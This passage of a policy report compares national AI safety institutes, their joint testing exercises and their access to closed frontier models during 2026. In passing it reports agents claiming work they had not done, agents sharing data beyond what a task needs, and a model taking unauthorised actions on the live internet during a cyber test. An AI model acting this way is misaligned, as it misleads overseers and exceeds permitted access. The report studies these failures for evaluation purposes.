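| Canada | not recorded | translated, graded, analysed | translated, graded, analysed |
| France | not recorded | supplied a benchmark, graded | added tasks, ran its own variations |
| EU AI Office | not recorded | commented on the analysis | ran cybersecurity tests |
| UK | led and ran tests | led and ran cybersecurity tests | led and ran cybersecurity tests |
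| US | led and ran tests | commented on the analysis | absent |
| Australia | not recorded | ran its own tests | ran cybersecurity tests |
| Kenya | not recorded | graded, analysed | wrote new tasks, graded, analysed |

Of the six bodies, only Singapore's led every exercise. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office moved from supporting roles to running models within five months. Japan moved from co-leading the language tests to translating and grading. Canada has no recorded model runs in any exercise.

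Adan and colleagues use the EU AI Office as their example of execution without design, because in July 2025 it ran cybersecurity tests but added no new ones. In its own investigation, the Office would choose the tests. Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's part as extractive collaboration because Singapore ran the tasks and set the scoring rules, even though Kenya wrote new tasks. They also point out that the automated judges were least reliable in languages such as Kiswahili, whose speakers had little say over how the judges worked.

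Canada's position was close to Kenya's, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues say it is impossible to tell from documents whether Canada chose its role or had no alternative. A choice seems more likely, because Canada could have repeated some of the tests. The models in the language exercise were free to download, the prompts were public, and scientists at Canada's National Research Council later studied six judge models with Singapore. Translating and analysing may have been the best use of a few researchers' time.

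The coding is a fair but coarse guide to who did what. Three researchers coded the African projects separately and settled their differences by discussion, but all the evidence comes from published reports. These may describe the leaders' work more fully, so "not recorded" does not mean that a member did nothing. The category of running one's own tests also covers very different amounts of work, from Australia's repeat of a single language to South Korea's runs with several models. The paper finds a link between independence and control of resources, but its authors acknowledge that this is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

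They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of an exercise, and have the right to publish its results and reuse the tools. For open-weight models, the Network would need to provide little beyond some computing power. For closed models, developers would have to agree to give more institutes access.

### Singapore and South Korea test office agents

A later study by two of the six bodies came closer to that recommendation than any of the Network's exercises. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes how the Singaporean and Korean institutes designed 12 office tasks together and then each built its own system for running them. Four researchers from each institute wrote the paper as equal authors.

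The tasks involve no attacker. An agent might welcome a new employee, process a refund or book a flight, and the evaluators watch what it does with the sensitive information it comes across. They distinguish five kinds of mistake:

- failing to recognise that data, such as a password, is sensitive
- sending information to the wrong people
- breaking a company's rules on handling data
- collecting or sharing more than the task needs
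- opening records or systems that have nothing to do with the task

To make the tests realistic, the institutes connected the agents to working copies of common office software and left irrelevant files in place. A second language model played the user and answered the agent's questions briefly, as a busy colleague might. Each institute built its own version, so they could see whether a finding depended on one team's software. The institutes planned this comparison, whereas three teams in the pilot had discovered such differences by accident.

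The study also measures safety separately from competence, unlike the July 2025 pass rate. Each task has between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the job correctly and others for handling data safely. The criteria are worded as factually as possible. For example, "No API keys were disclosed in any email" leaves a judge model less room for error than "no sensitive information was disclosed".

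If an agent never reaches the step that a safety criterion covers, such as sending an email, the evaluators leave that criterion out of the safety score. An agent that breaks down when only four of a task's ten safety criteria apply can therefore score 100% by meeting those four, even though it never reached the risky part. The institutes also track how often criteria do not apply, because evaluators need both numbers to tell a careful agent from one that barely started.

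None of the three agents tested was both fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. Agents often finished the job but read records they did not need or sent details to people who should not have had them. Some also claimed to have done things they had not done. The simulated user also caused problems, sometimes switching roles with the agent. The results show that a company should not assume an agent acted safely because it finished a task, though twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often an office agent leaks data.

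South Korea's institute has taken on more of the testing work. In February 2025 it translated and graded replies for tests that Singapore ran. In the 2026 study it designed scenarios, built its own test environment and ran the agents in it. Two institutes working on one problem can probably divide authority more easily than nine with different languages and schedules.

### Practice on models behind the frontier

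No government could have used the results of the Network's exercises to decide whether a new frontier model was safe. The models tested seem to have raised little concern. Llama-3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral Large had all been public for months, and the two open-weight models in the hacking tests solved around a tenth or fewer of the professional puzzles.

All three reports state that the main aim was to improve testing methods, and the results partly support this. A program that misreads an answer from Llama would misread the same answer from a better model, and a puzzle with the wrong file name is faulty whichever model attempts it. Open-weight models also suited this purpose because every member could use them.

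Some lessons, however, depend on the model. Seah and colleagues caution that a more capable agent might make good use of extra tokens where Models E and F wasted them. An evaluator who copied their token limit could underestimate a newer model. The useful lesson is to try several limits first, because the numbers will go out of date. Since 2025, judge models may also have improved, and agents may have become better at recognising a test.

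Later exercises applied only some of the lessons from earlier ones, which matters if the aim was better methods. For the agent tests, Singapore used two judge models instead of one, kept their verdicts off the main grading sheet and asked the graders to record more about each reply. These changes addressed weaknesses in the language exercise. Vij and colleagues had also recommended several runs in every language, but the fraud and leakage results still came from a single run. The cybersecurity strand was much stronger in this respect, with ten attempts per puzzle, and found that uncertainty stopped falling after about five.

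The consensus document that UK AISI published for the Network in 2026 recommends deciding on an evaluation's purpose first, checking transcripts, and describing the method in full. Deciding on the purpose first would have made it clear which of the pilot's SQuAD2.0 scores to use. Evaluators found the wrong file name by checking transcripts, and a full description of the method would have exposed the different length limits before anyone compared scores. These rules are unlikely to surprise an experienced scientist, but the exercises show what happens when good teams neglect them, which may persuade a new institute more than the rules alone.

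Adan and colleagues found no fourth joint exercise published by October 2026, more than a year after the July 2025 tests. The Network has not yet shown whether its methods work on the agents that companies now use. Members could learn a good deal by repeating the fraud and leakage tasks on newer open-weight models, with several runs in each language. They already have the translated tasks and the graders' guide.

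## Who could test the most advanced models in 2026

The models that most worried governments in 2026 were closed, so no institute could download them for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI decided who could use them, and from June the US government strongly influenced those decisions.

### Mythos Preview, April to early June

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model only to selected organisations. Most belonged to Project Glasswing, whose partners use the model to find and fix software flaws. The Decoder counts 12 American technology companies in the inner circle and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. UK AISI received the model for safety testing. The first group included no organisation based in the EU, according to Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*.

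Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. The EU AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that discussions with Anthropic had not led to access, according to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She also described the findings of "our analysis of the model", which, without access, must have relied on published results and on what Anthropic told her staff.

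UK AISI could test the model more than once. In May it ran a newer version, which completed the 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. A difference of about 40 percentage points would make chance an unlikely explanation. The success on the industrial system is better evidence of progress.

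Anthropic widened access on 2 June, when it said it had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Japanese government was among them, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had promised Japan this access during a visit to Tokyo in May. Japan thus got the model through its finance minister and Bessent, and neither report mentions J-AISI.

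### The June directive

Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was the first model of this class that the public could use. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese research company, noted on 17 June that they were still off.

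*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the older Mythos Preview after the shutdown, and that about 200 organisations had received the model by then. It isn't clear whether UK AISI also kept access.

By 27 June the US government had allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

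The government later lifted the export controls, though the exact date is unclear, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that even after the first easing, foreign institutions did not know whether they would get Mythos. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 by August, when it reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. According to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı*, Anthropic explained that the model's restrictions had been deliberately removed for the test and that it had been given internet access.

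Accounts differ on who made the decisions over the summer. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that the government had to approve both companies' partner lists. According to Quartz (2026), a White House official said in July that any dealings with developers were voluntary and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, since a company that the government has just ordered to withdraw two models is unlikely to refuse its requests.

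### Mythos 5.1 and the autumn dispute

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for vetted American organisations only. UK AISI did not test it before release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The British Cabinet Office replied that the institute had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release.

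Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. In August, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean for Britain.

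The American role was clearer with the next releases. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep their new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior official who justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, UK AISI may have tested GPT-6 Astra only after an American review.

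If a rule requires American testers to go first, other institutes can lose pre-release access without being formally refused. Suppose the American review takes three weeks and the developer launches the model the day after it ends. UK AISI would then get the model at the same time as paying customers.

The White House reversed its position after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays The Telegraph's report of 11 October that UK AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep early access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between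 the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days, but it is unclear whether the institute ever received that model.

UK AISI's next results suggest that its access was working again. On 1 December it published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that the institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and that the models solved it the first time it was used.

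The institute calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. But the attack was easier because no human defenders were watching, a standard Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models also ran without their safeguards.

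### What is on record for the six bodies

The table shows who could test the most advanced models as of early December 2026, with UK AISI included for comparison. Where an entry is "Not established", the institute may not have asked for a model, the developer may have refused, or the institute may be testing the model under a confidentiality agreement.

| Body | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Other access on record |
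|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | tested from April | tested by August | none before release | tested before release | GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards |
| EU AI Office | talks only, as of 6 May | not established | not established | not established | offer of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May |
| Japan | not established | not established | not established | not established | agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
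| South Korea | not established | not established | not established | not established | 42 models already on the market |
| Singapore | not established | not established | not established | not established | models on general release |
| Canada | not established | not established | not established | not established | talks about OpenAI's safety procedures |
| France | not established | not established | not established | not established | models in the Network's joint tests |

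The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* lists the AI Office among the bodies OpenAI was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber with. This is evidence that the Office had access to the model, but not that anyone there tested it.

Japan's agreement with Anthropic is about evaluation methods, according to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). An official comparison published by Japan AISI lists privileged access to top models for the British institute and pre-release testing agreements for the American one, but neither for the Japanese one.

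All six bodies can probably study some of this technology as ordinary customers. Dünya reports that Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells widely, is built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but has stricter safeguards for hacking and biology. An institute could therefore test how well those safeguards work in French or Korean, but it could not test what Mythos 5.1 can do.

### Access for cyber defence

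Several governments obtained these models for their cybersecurity agencies or ministries, which use them to look for flaws to repair in their own software. Evaluators instead give a model tasks of known difficulty, change the conditions and measure how often it succeeds.

Suppose an agency asks a model to check a tax office's software, and the model finds 40 flaws. The tax office can fix them, but the agency doesn't know how many flaws the model missed, or whether it could have broken into the tax office's systems without seeing the code. To find out, an evaluator could plant 50 known flaws in a program and count how many the model finds, or build a network like Zero Energy and let the model attack it. An agreement that allows only defensive use may rule out the second test.

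ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the best-documented case. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that Anthropic offered the agency Mythos after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, but that an ENISA official said the agency did not yet have active access. The directive therefore probably delayed access that had not yet begun, although Constantin's June report says the directive cut ENISA off.

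The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency did not get Mythos 5.1. It already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and also received GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, but it did not get a Mythos model until five months after Anthropic announced the first one.

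Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that the offer to ENISA came through Project Glasswing, whose members may use the model only for defence. The Commission may therefore mean looking for flaws in European software when it says "testing". The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency has. The article treats ENISA's access as an early example of the AI Act in practice, but the agency got the model by negotiation, and as of late November the Commission had not announced any use of its power to demand access.

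CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained in June that ENISA had spent weeks "petitioning a private American lab", and called for an AI Office that can evaluate models' hacking abilities itself. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was less worried. He told the parliamentary committee in May that companies were already using weaker models successfully to repair their software. His argument is persuasive for defence, because an agency can fix many flaws with a weaker model, but an evaluator has to test the best model itself to learn what it can do.

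ENISA's access could still help the AI Office, because Glasswing members may share their findings with regulators. ENISA could tell the Office what kinds of flaws the model finds and how much human help it needs. Japan and South Korea could make similar arrangements. Japan obtained Mythos to strengthen its cyber defence, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026), and South Korea's internet security agency receives OpenAI's models for the same purpose.

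### Reasons for restricting access

Anthropic originally restricted access to Mythos Preview because criminals could exploit the same flaws that defenders want to repair. Techzine reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, one of them 27 years old. The risk of misuse is a good reason not to sell such a model to everyone, but a weaker reason to exclude a public institute. About 200 organisations had received the preview by June, and adding all six bodies would have increased that number by only 3%.

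The June directive was based on nationality. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could misuse the models. Anthropic believed the immediate cause of the directive was a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, which it described as potentially narrow. According to Minval Politika, the order covered the foreign employees of American AI companies. Nationality is a crude way to judge who is dangerous, since the order would also have covered most British evaluators, whose work includes finding jailbreaks so that developers can fix them. The European Commission replied that security was a shared concern and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

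A government that wants to keep its allies' help could exempt named institutes from such an order. The partial easing in late June covered American organisations, many of them large companies.

Developers also worry about the tester's security. Anthropic and ENISA had to agree on arrangements for "secure access", according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Sharing a model's weights is riskier than giving access through an API, because a developer can see unusual activity and close the account if an attacker steals an evaluator's password, but cannot get back a stolen copy of the weights. Most tests of hacking ability need only the API, provided the developer switches off the safeguards. The developers may also be no more secure than the institutes. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies could not prevent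 a hostile state from stealing their models.

Each institute that tests a model also takes up the developer's staff time, may delay a launch and could reveal secrets to competitors. However, in November OpenAI agreed to give four private evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, "deep access" to its systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, this can include source code, training data and models still in development. OpenAI evidently believes it can protect its secrets while outsiders work with them. Political pressure contributed to the decision, since OpenAI had promised independent assessments in an agreement with the White House.

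The price of running a test is a smaller obstacle. Ten runs of Zero Energy would cost $1,680 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, which any of the six bodies could afford. Building the range was much harder. UK AISI needed five months, an American security company and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

Meanwhile, American testers have been gaining access. In May, US CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had updated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A developer that has just completed an American review may see little benefit in six more. The institutes could reduce the burden on developers by agreeing on common tests or by appointing one institute to run them for all.

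### What UK AISI and US CAISI could share

An institute without access to a model can still learn from an institute that has access. Thurnherr suggests that UK AISI and US CAISI ask two questions about each piece of information: whether it is confidential to a company, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or endanger national security. If both answers are no, they should share it with the whole Network. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. Otherwise, at least one answer is unclear, and they should decide case by case.

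| Information | Thurnherr's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Evaluation software and standards, definitions of AI incidents, lessons on running an institute | share with the Network |
| Results on released models, detailed test methods, forecasts, early research | decide case by case |
| Results on unreleased models, access to those models, weights, reports of cyberattacks on developers | withhold from the Network, perhaps share with an ally |

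Each additional recipient of a report adds a chance of a leak. Suppose every institute has a 2% chance of leaking a given report, independently of the others. Sharing it with all nine other members of the Network instead of one ally would then raise the chance of at least one leak from 2% to about 17% (1 − 0.98⁹).

Developers give UK AISI their models voluntarily, so a leak could also lead them to end its access. Every other institute would then lose its best source. The September dispute probably increased this risk. US officials wanted to review new models before foreign partners saw them, and would likely object if UK AISI passed unpublished results to nine other members.

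Zero Energy shows how the categories could apply to a real test. UK AISI has already published the main result. The full transcripts are more dangerous, because the models devised new attack techniques that a criminal might copy. The range falls in between. Another institute could use it to check the British result, but if it leaked, developers could train their models on it, and high scores would then mean little.

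Published results can be enough for a government to warn its citizens. After the December tests, the NCSC told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and much of that advice would also apply in Canada or Japan. Cybersecurity guidance on the website of Kashiwa City (2026), near Tokyo, already appears to cite UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview.

Second-hand results are harder to check, because readers cannot compare code and logs as the teams in the Network's first joint exercise did. They know about the router mistake in Zero Energy because UK AISI disclosed it, and they have to trust that the institute found every other serious fault. Readers can check even less of US CAISI's work, because it has stopped publishing its reports on particular models. It could still share results privately after a model's release, when a leak would do less commercial harm.

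The British results also cover only what UK AISI chose to test. Zero Energy does not show whether GPT-6 Astra would help with a Korean rental fraud or give away a password in Khmer. Other institutes can test the public version for these faults after launch, but the developer then has less time to fix them before customers encounter them.

One solution would be for institutes without access to an unreleased model to send their tests to an institute that has it. South Korea's institute, for example, could send its fraud prompts to UK AISI, which would run them on the model and return the scores with a few harmless examples. The Korean evaluators would decide what to test, and the model would stay where the developer had agreed to put it. The developer would have to approve the exchange, and UK AISI would need graders who read Korean or a judge model that Korean speakers had checked. The exchange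 would not teach the Korean staff to draw out a model's best performance, because they would never work with the model directly, but it could reveal a fault before launch that a British team would have missed.

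## What the six bodies add beyond the British and American institutes

The table compares the six bodies using the newest figures available in early December 2026. "Not established" marks a figure that may exist in public documents but is hard to find.

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Staff | Yearly money | Power to compel developers | Published model tests | Role in joint tests, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
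| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University, with IMDA | government designation | no public figure | under US$8 million for the whole research centre | none | tests of released models, mostly with partners | led in all three exercises |
| Japan | IPA | government decision | 31 (April 2026) | about $55 million, one-off (fiscal 2025) | none; bill expected in 2027 | attack-code scores for two models (October 2026) | co-led one, then translated and graded |
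| South Korea | ETRI | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | about 30 researchers (January 2026) | not established | none; the science minister can demand records | one Kakao model (December 2025); most of 42 evaluations unpublished (August 2026) | translated and graded, then ran its own variations |
| Canada | innovation department, with CIFAR and the NRC | government decision | no public figure (July 2026) | about US$7 million (2024), plus C$50 million over an unstated period (June 2026) | none | none on its web page (July 2026) | translated, graded and analysed |
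| France | four agencies under two government offices | government decision, no legal personality | no public figure | no public figure | none | none of a frontier model | supplied a benchmark, then ran its own variations |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act | 145, with 38 in the safety team (July 2026) | not established | information, model access and fines | none under its own powers (November 2026) | commented, then ran cybersecurity tests |

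Japan's institute, South Korea's researchers and the AI Office's safety team total about 99 people, some of whom do not run tests. UK AISI alone has over 100 technical staff. Canada may be about to hire more evaluators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canada's National Research Council has advertised for people to evaluate frontier models, and that Canada has renamed its institute the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute.

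### What would be missing without them

The six bodies' clearest addition is testing in more languages. In the Network's February 2025 exercise, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea provided the speakers for at least five of the ten languages, and Singapore ran the tests in all ten. Translators hired by Britain or the United States would not necessarily have known which frauds or insults to test for. Some of this work would exist without any institute, since universities and companies built many of the Korean test sets. The institutes contributed by organising one shared test across ten languages, which few companies would have paid for by themselves.

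The six bodies have added less by independently repeating others' tests. When two teams get different scores, as happened in the Network's pilot, the scores alone don't show which team made the mistake. A third result that matches one of them suggests where to look. However, there seems to be no published case of any of the six repeating a British or American test of a frontier model. Lack of access explains much of this, but not all, because any of them could check UK AISI's findings on the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

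The AI Office adds the power to compel developers, whereas UK AISI and US CAISI both get their models by agreement. Schwab and colleagues found a public evaluation body in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only the AI Office could act on its findings. This power was still mostly theoretical as of late November, because the Commission had not announced using it to test a model.

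Japan applies pressure less formally. Its 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to fill in check sheets on testing. The system must pass verification before release and again after a major model update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". J-AISI could write the tests behind those check sheets, although the guideline covers only companies that sell to the government.

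The six bodies' software would be easy to replace because UK AISI already gives away Inspect, but their test sets would be harder to replace. For example, a team in London would have struggled to write AnswerCarefully, a Japanese test set from one of J-AISI's partner bodies.

National and European bodies are almost the only source of public oversight of domestic developers, but so far they have provided little of it. South Korea tests models only after their launch, Canada has not published the terms of its memorandum with Cohere, and France has published no safety test of Mistral's models.

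Governments also want technical advice from people who work for them. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a think-tank opinion article from CEPA, argues that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or classified American assessments. British institute results meet part of this need because other governments can read them when they are published, as UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos was in April, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). But UK AISI would be unlikely to review OpenAI's rules for reporting dangerous users on behalf of a Canadian minister. Most such advice is private, so outsiders can't judge its quality. A government doesn't automatically trust its own institute, as the Japanese Cabinet Office's criticism of J-AISI shows.

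### The case against six more institutes

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that the money and people would do more good in fewer places. Every institute needs secure computers, working test software and staff to negotiate with developers before it can test anything. Suppose 60 evaluators are available and each institute needs five of them for this groundwork. Six institutes of ten people each would have 30 people left between them to run tests, while one institute of 60 would have 55.

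Some duplication has already happened. Japan built its own testing program for companies, although Singapore's was free to use and served much the same purpose. Developers may also have to answer similar questions from several governments, and CEPA warns of overlapping evaluation regimes with confusing standards.

EU and South Korean law already treat some models differently. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. South Korea's threshold is 10^26, and Schwab and colleagues note that a model must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore normally carry extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

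Small budgets make the problem worse. Singapore's and Canada's regular budgets together come to about $15 million a year, well below the $26 million that the Institute for Progress considered the minimum for the American centre alone. Both budgets also pay for research that has little to do with frontier models. Neither country could run a full testing programme on that money.

The most serious complaint about the six bodies concerns their choice of subjects. Their published work mostly covers languages, data leaks, local customs and ordinary business applications. None of it measures human uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of novices the same laboratory planning task and letting only one group use the model. Human uplift testing appears in only two of the documents that Schwab and colleagues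 mapped, the EU's Code of Practice and a UK AISI paper.

UK AISI can also show that developers act on its findings. Before GPT-5's release in 2025, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and a CEPA article reports that all were fixed before launch. The article is an enthusiastic defence of the institute, but no comparable fix seems to have been publicly reported for any of the six bodies.

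### How well the record answers it

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) responds to a related complaint, that institutes overlap with older agencies and standards bodies, by arguing that overlap can provide additional lines of defence. The same can be true of overlap between institutes if they use different methods. Suppose two teams each miss 30% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, only 9% of the faults will get past both. If they share prompts, software and a judge model, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the share that gets past both will stay close to 30%.

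Singapore and South Korea followed this logic when they studied office agents, each building its own test system so that they could compare results. A second checklist program for companies does much less to catch faults in frontier models. The complaint about duplication is therefore fair for some of the software and guides, but not for the joint studies.

The complaint about scarce specialists applies mainly to engineers. A Farsi grader in Canada or a professor in Seoul would probably not have joined UK AISI, so their work takes little away from frontier testing. But J-AISI and the AI Office want the same kind of engineers as UK AISI and have trouble finding them. There seem to be no public figures on where their current engineers worked before, so it is hard to say how much other institutes lose to them.

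On dangerous capabilities, the critic is mostly right. The exceptions are the AI Office's part in the joint hacking tests, Japan's scores for attack code and South Korea's work on chemical and biological weapons. South Korea has published no scores from the weapons work, and the French agencies also handle secret material, so an outsider can't tell a serious secret programme from a very small one. Given what is known about access, a large secret programme on closed models is unlikely, but there is too little public evidence to rule one out.

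Language tests can also bear on the worst risks. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon in English but agrees in Korean, an attacker only needs a translation program. In the February 2025 exercise, the trick prompts worked more often in Korean than in English, but the exercise did not include weapons questions, so it does not show that weapons safeguards fail in the same way. A joint test could combine UK AISI's weapons questions and access to the models with the South Korean institute's knowledge of Korean. This would answer part of the criticism, though neither institute has announced such a test.

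### Two attempts to measure national capacity

Two 2026 studies compare countries more systematically. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including Britain and the homes of all six bodies. They count a developer as frontier if it has trained a model with more than about 10^26 operations, so Mistral and Cohere do not qualify. They searched laws, official guidance and strategies for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a type of provision as absent only after completing a fixed search, and asked outside experts to check the results. The data end on 30 July 2026, three days before the EU's new enforcement powers began.

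The 101 documents contained 382 provisions, of which only 22% were binding. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding, and 90 allowed or required companies or agencies to test their own systems. The EU had 26 binding provisions across all four areas and South Korea had eight, while none of Japan's 25 provisions was binding. France had no binding AI law of its own in these areas and relied on the EU's. Canada had no duty to report serious incidents.

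Schwab and colleagues also sort jurisdictions by who does the testing. The EU places the duty on developers. In Britain, Japan and Canada, the state builds a testing body and developers take part by agreement. Singapore publishes methods that companies may use. South Korea is harder to place because the draft paper contradicts itself. According to its summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, but a later section describes Article 30 of the Korean law as one.

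The grouping is based on documents, so it can miss what a body is able to do in practice. It places Japan beside Britain as a state that tests models itself, although Japan's Cabinet Office wrote in April that J-AISI lacked the people and resources to carry out evaluations. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they record a body's powers but not its staff, budget or technical ability. They also leave out defence and national security, which may hide some of the French agencies' work. Because they based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, the EU was likely to do well.

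The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers 24 countries, including Britain, the United States, China and the five countries whose national bodies are among the six. It counts EU law for France, Germany and Italy rather than assessing the EU as a unit. Zeng Yi, who works at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also chairs the AI Office's scientific panel. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent.

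The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public information available by 31 August 2026. They then applied fixed rules to convert the answers into a grade on each of 22 indicators, from S (the highest) to D. They did not combine the grades into a national score or ranking. The study describes a grade of S or A as indicating "relatively stable arrangements".

Countries did best on institutions and organisation, where 51% of grades were S or A, compared with 34% for technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 40% of the countries had stable arrangements for red teaming and similar tests, and only five of the 24 had stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI. The 13 high-income countries, which include all five with national bodies, did better overall than the rest. The written findings mostly cover groups of countries, so they are of little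 use for comparing individual ones, for example Canada and South Korea.

A country can earn an A for red teaming if its institutions have published attack results for particular models and test results for complete systems or agents, even if no public body ran the tests. XL-SafetyBench, led by a Korean company, would therefore seem to count towards South Korea's grade, while the evaluations that its public institute kept private would not. An institute with five evaluators gets the same "yes" as one with a hundred. The World Internet Conference warns that a lack of public evidence for an arrangement does not prove that a country lacks it.

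Neither study can show whether a team could run a hard test alone. A direct way to find out would be to give each institute the same open-weight model, a copy of the same unfamiliar computer network, an equal computing budget and two weeks to get the model to break in. Differences in the results would then come mainly from the teams. If one team's agent succeeded in six of ten runs and another's in none, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance would be only about 1%.

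### Specialists or full-service institutes

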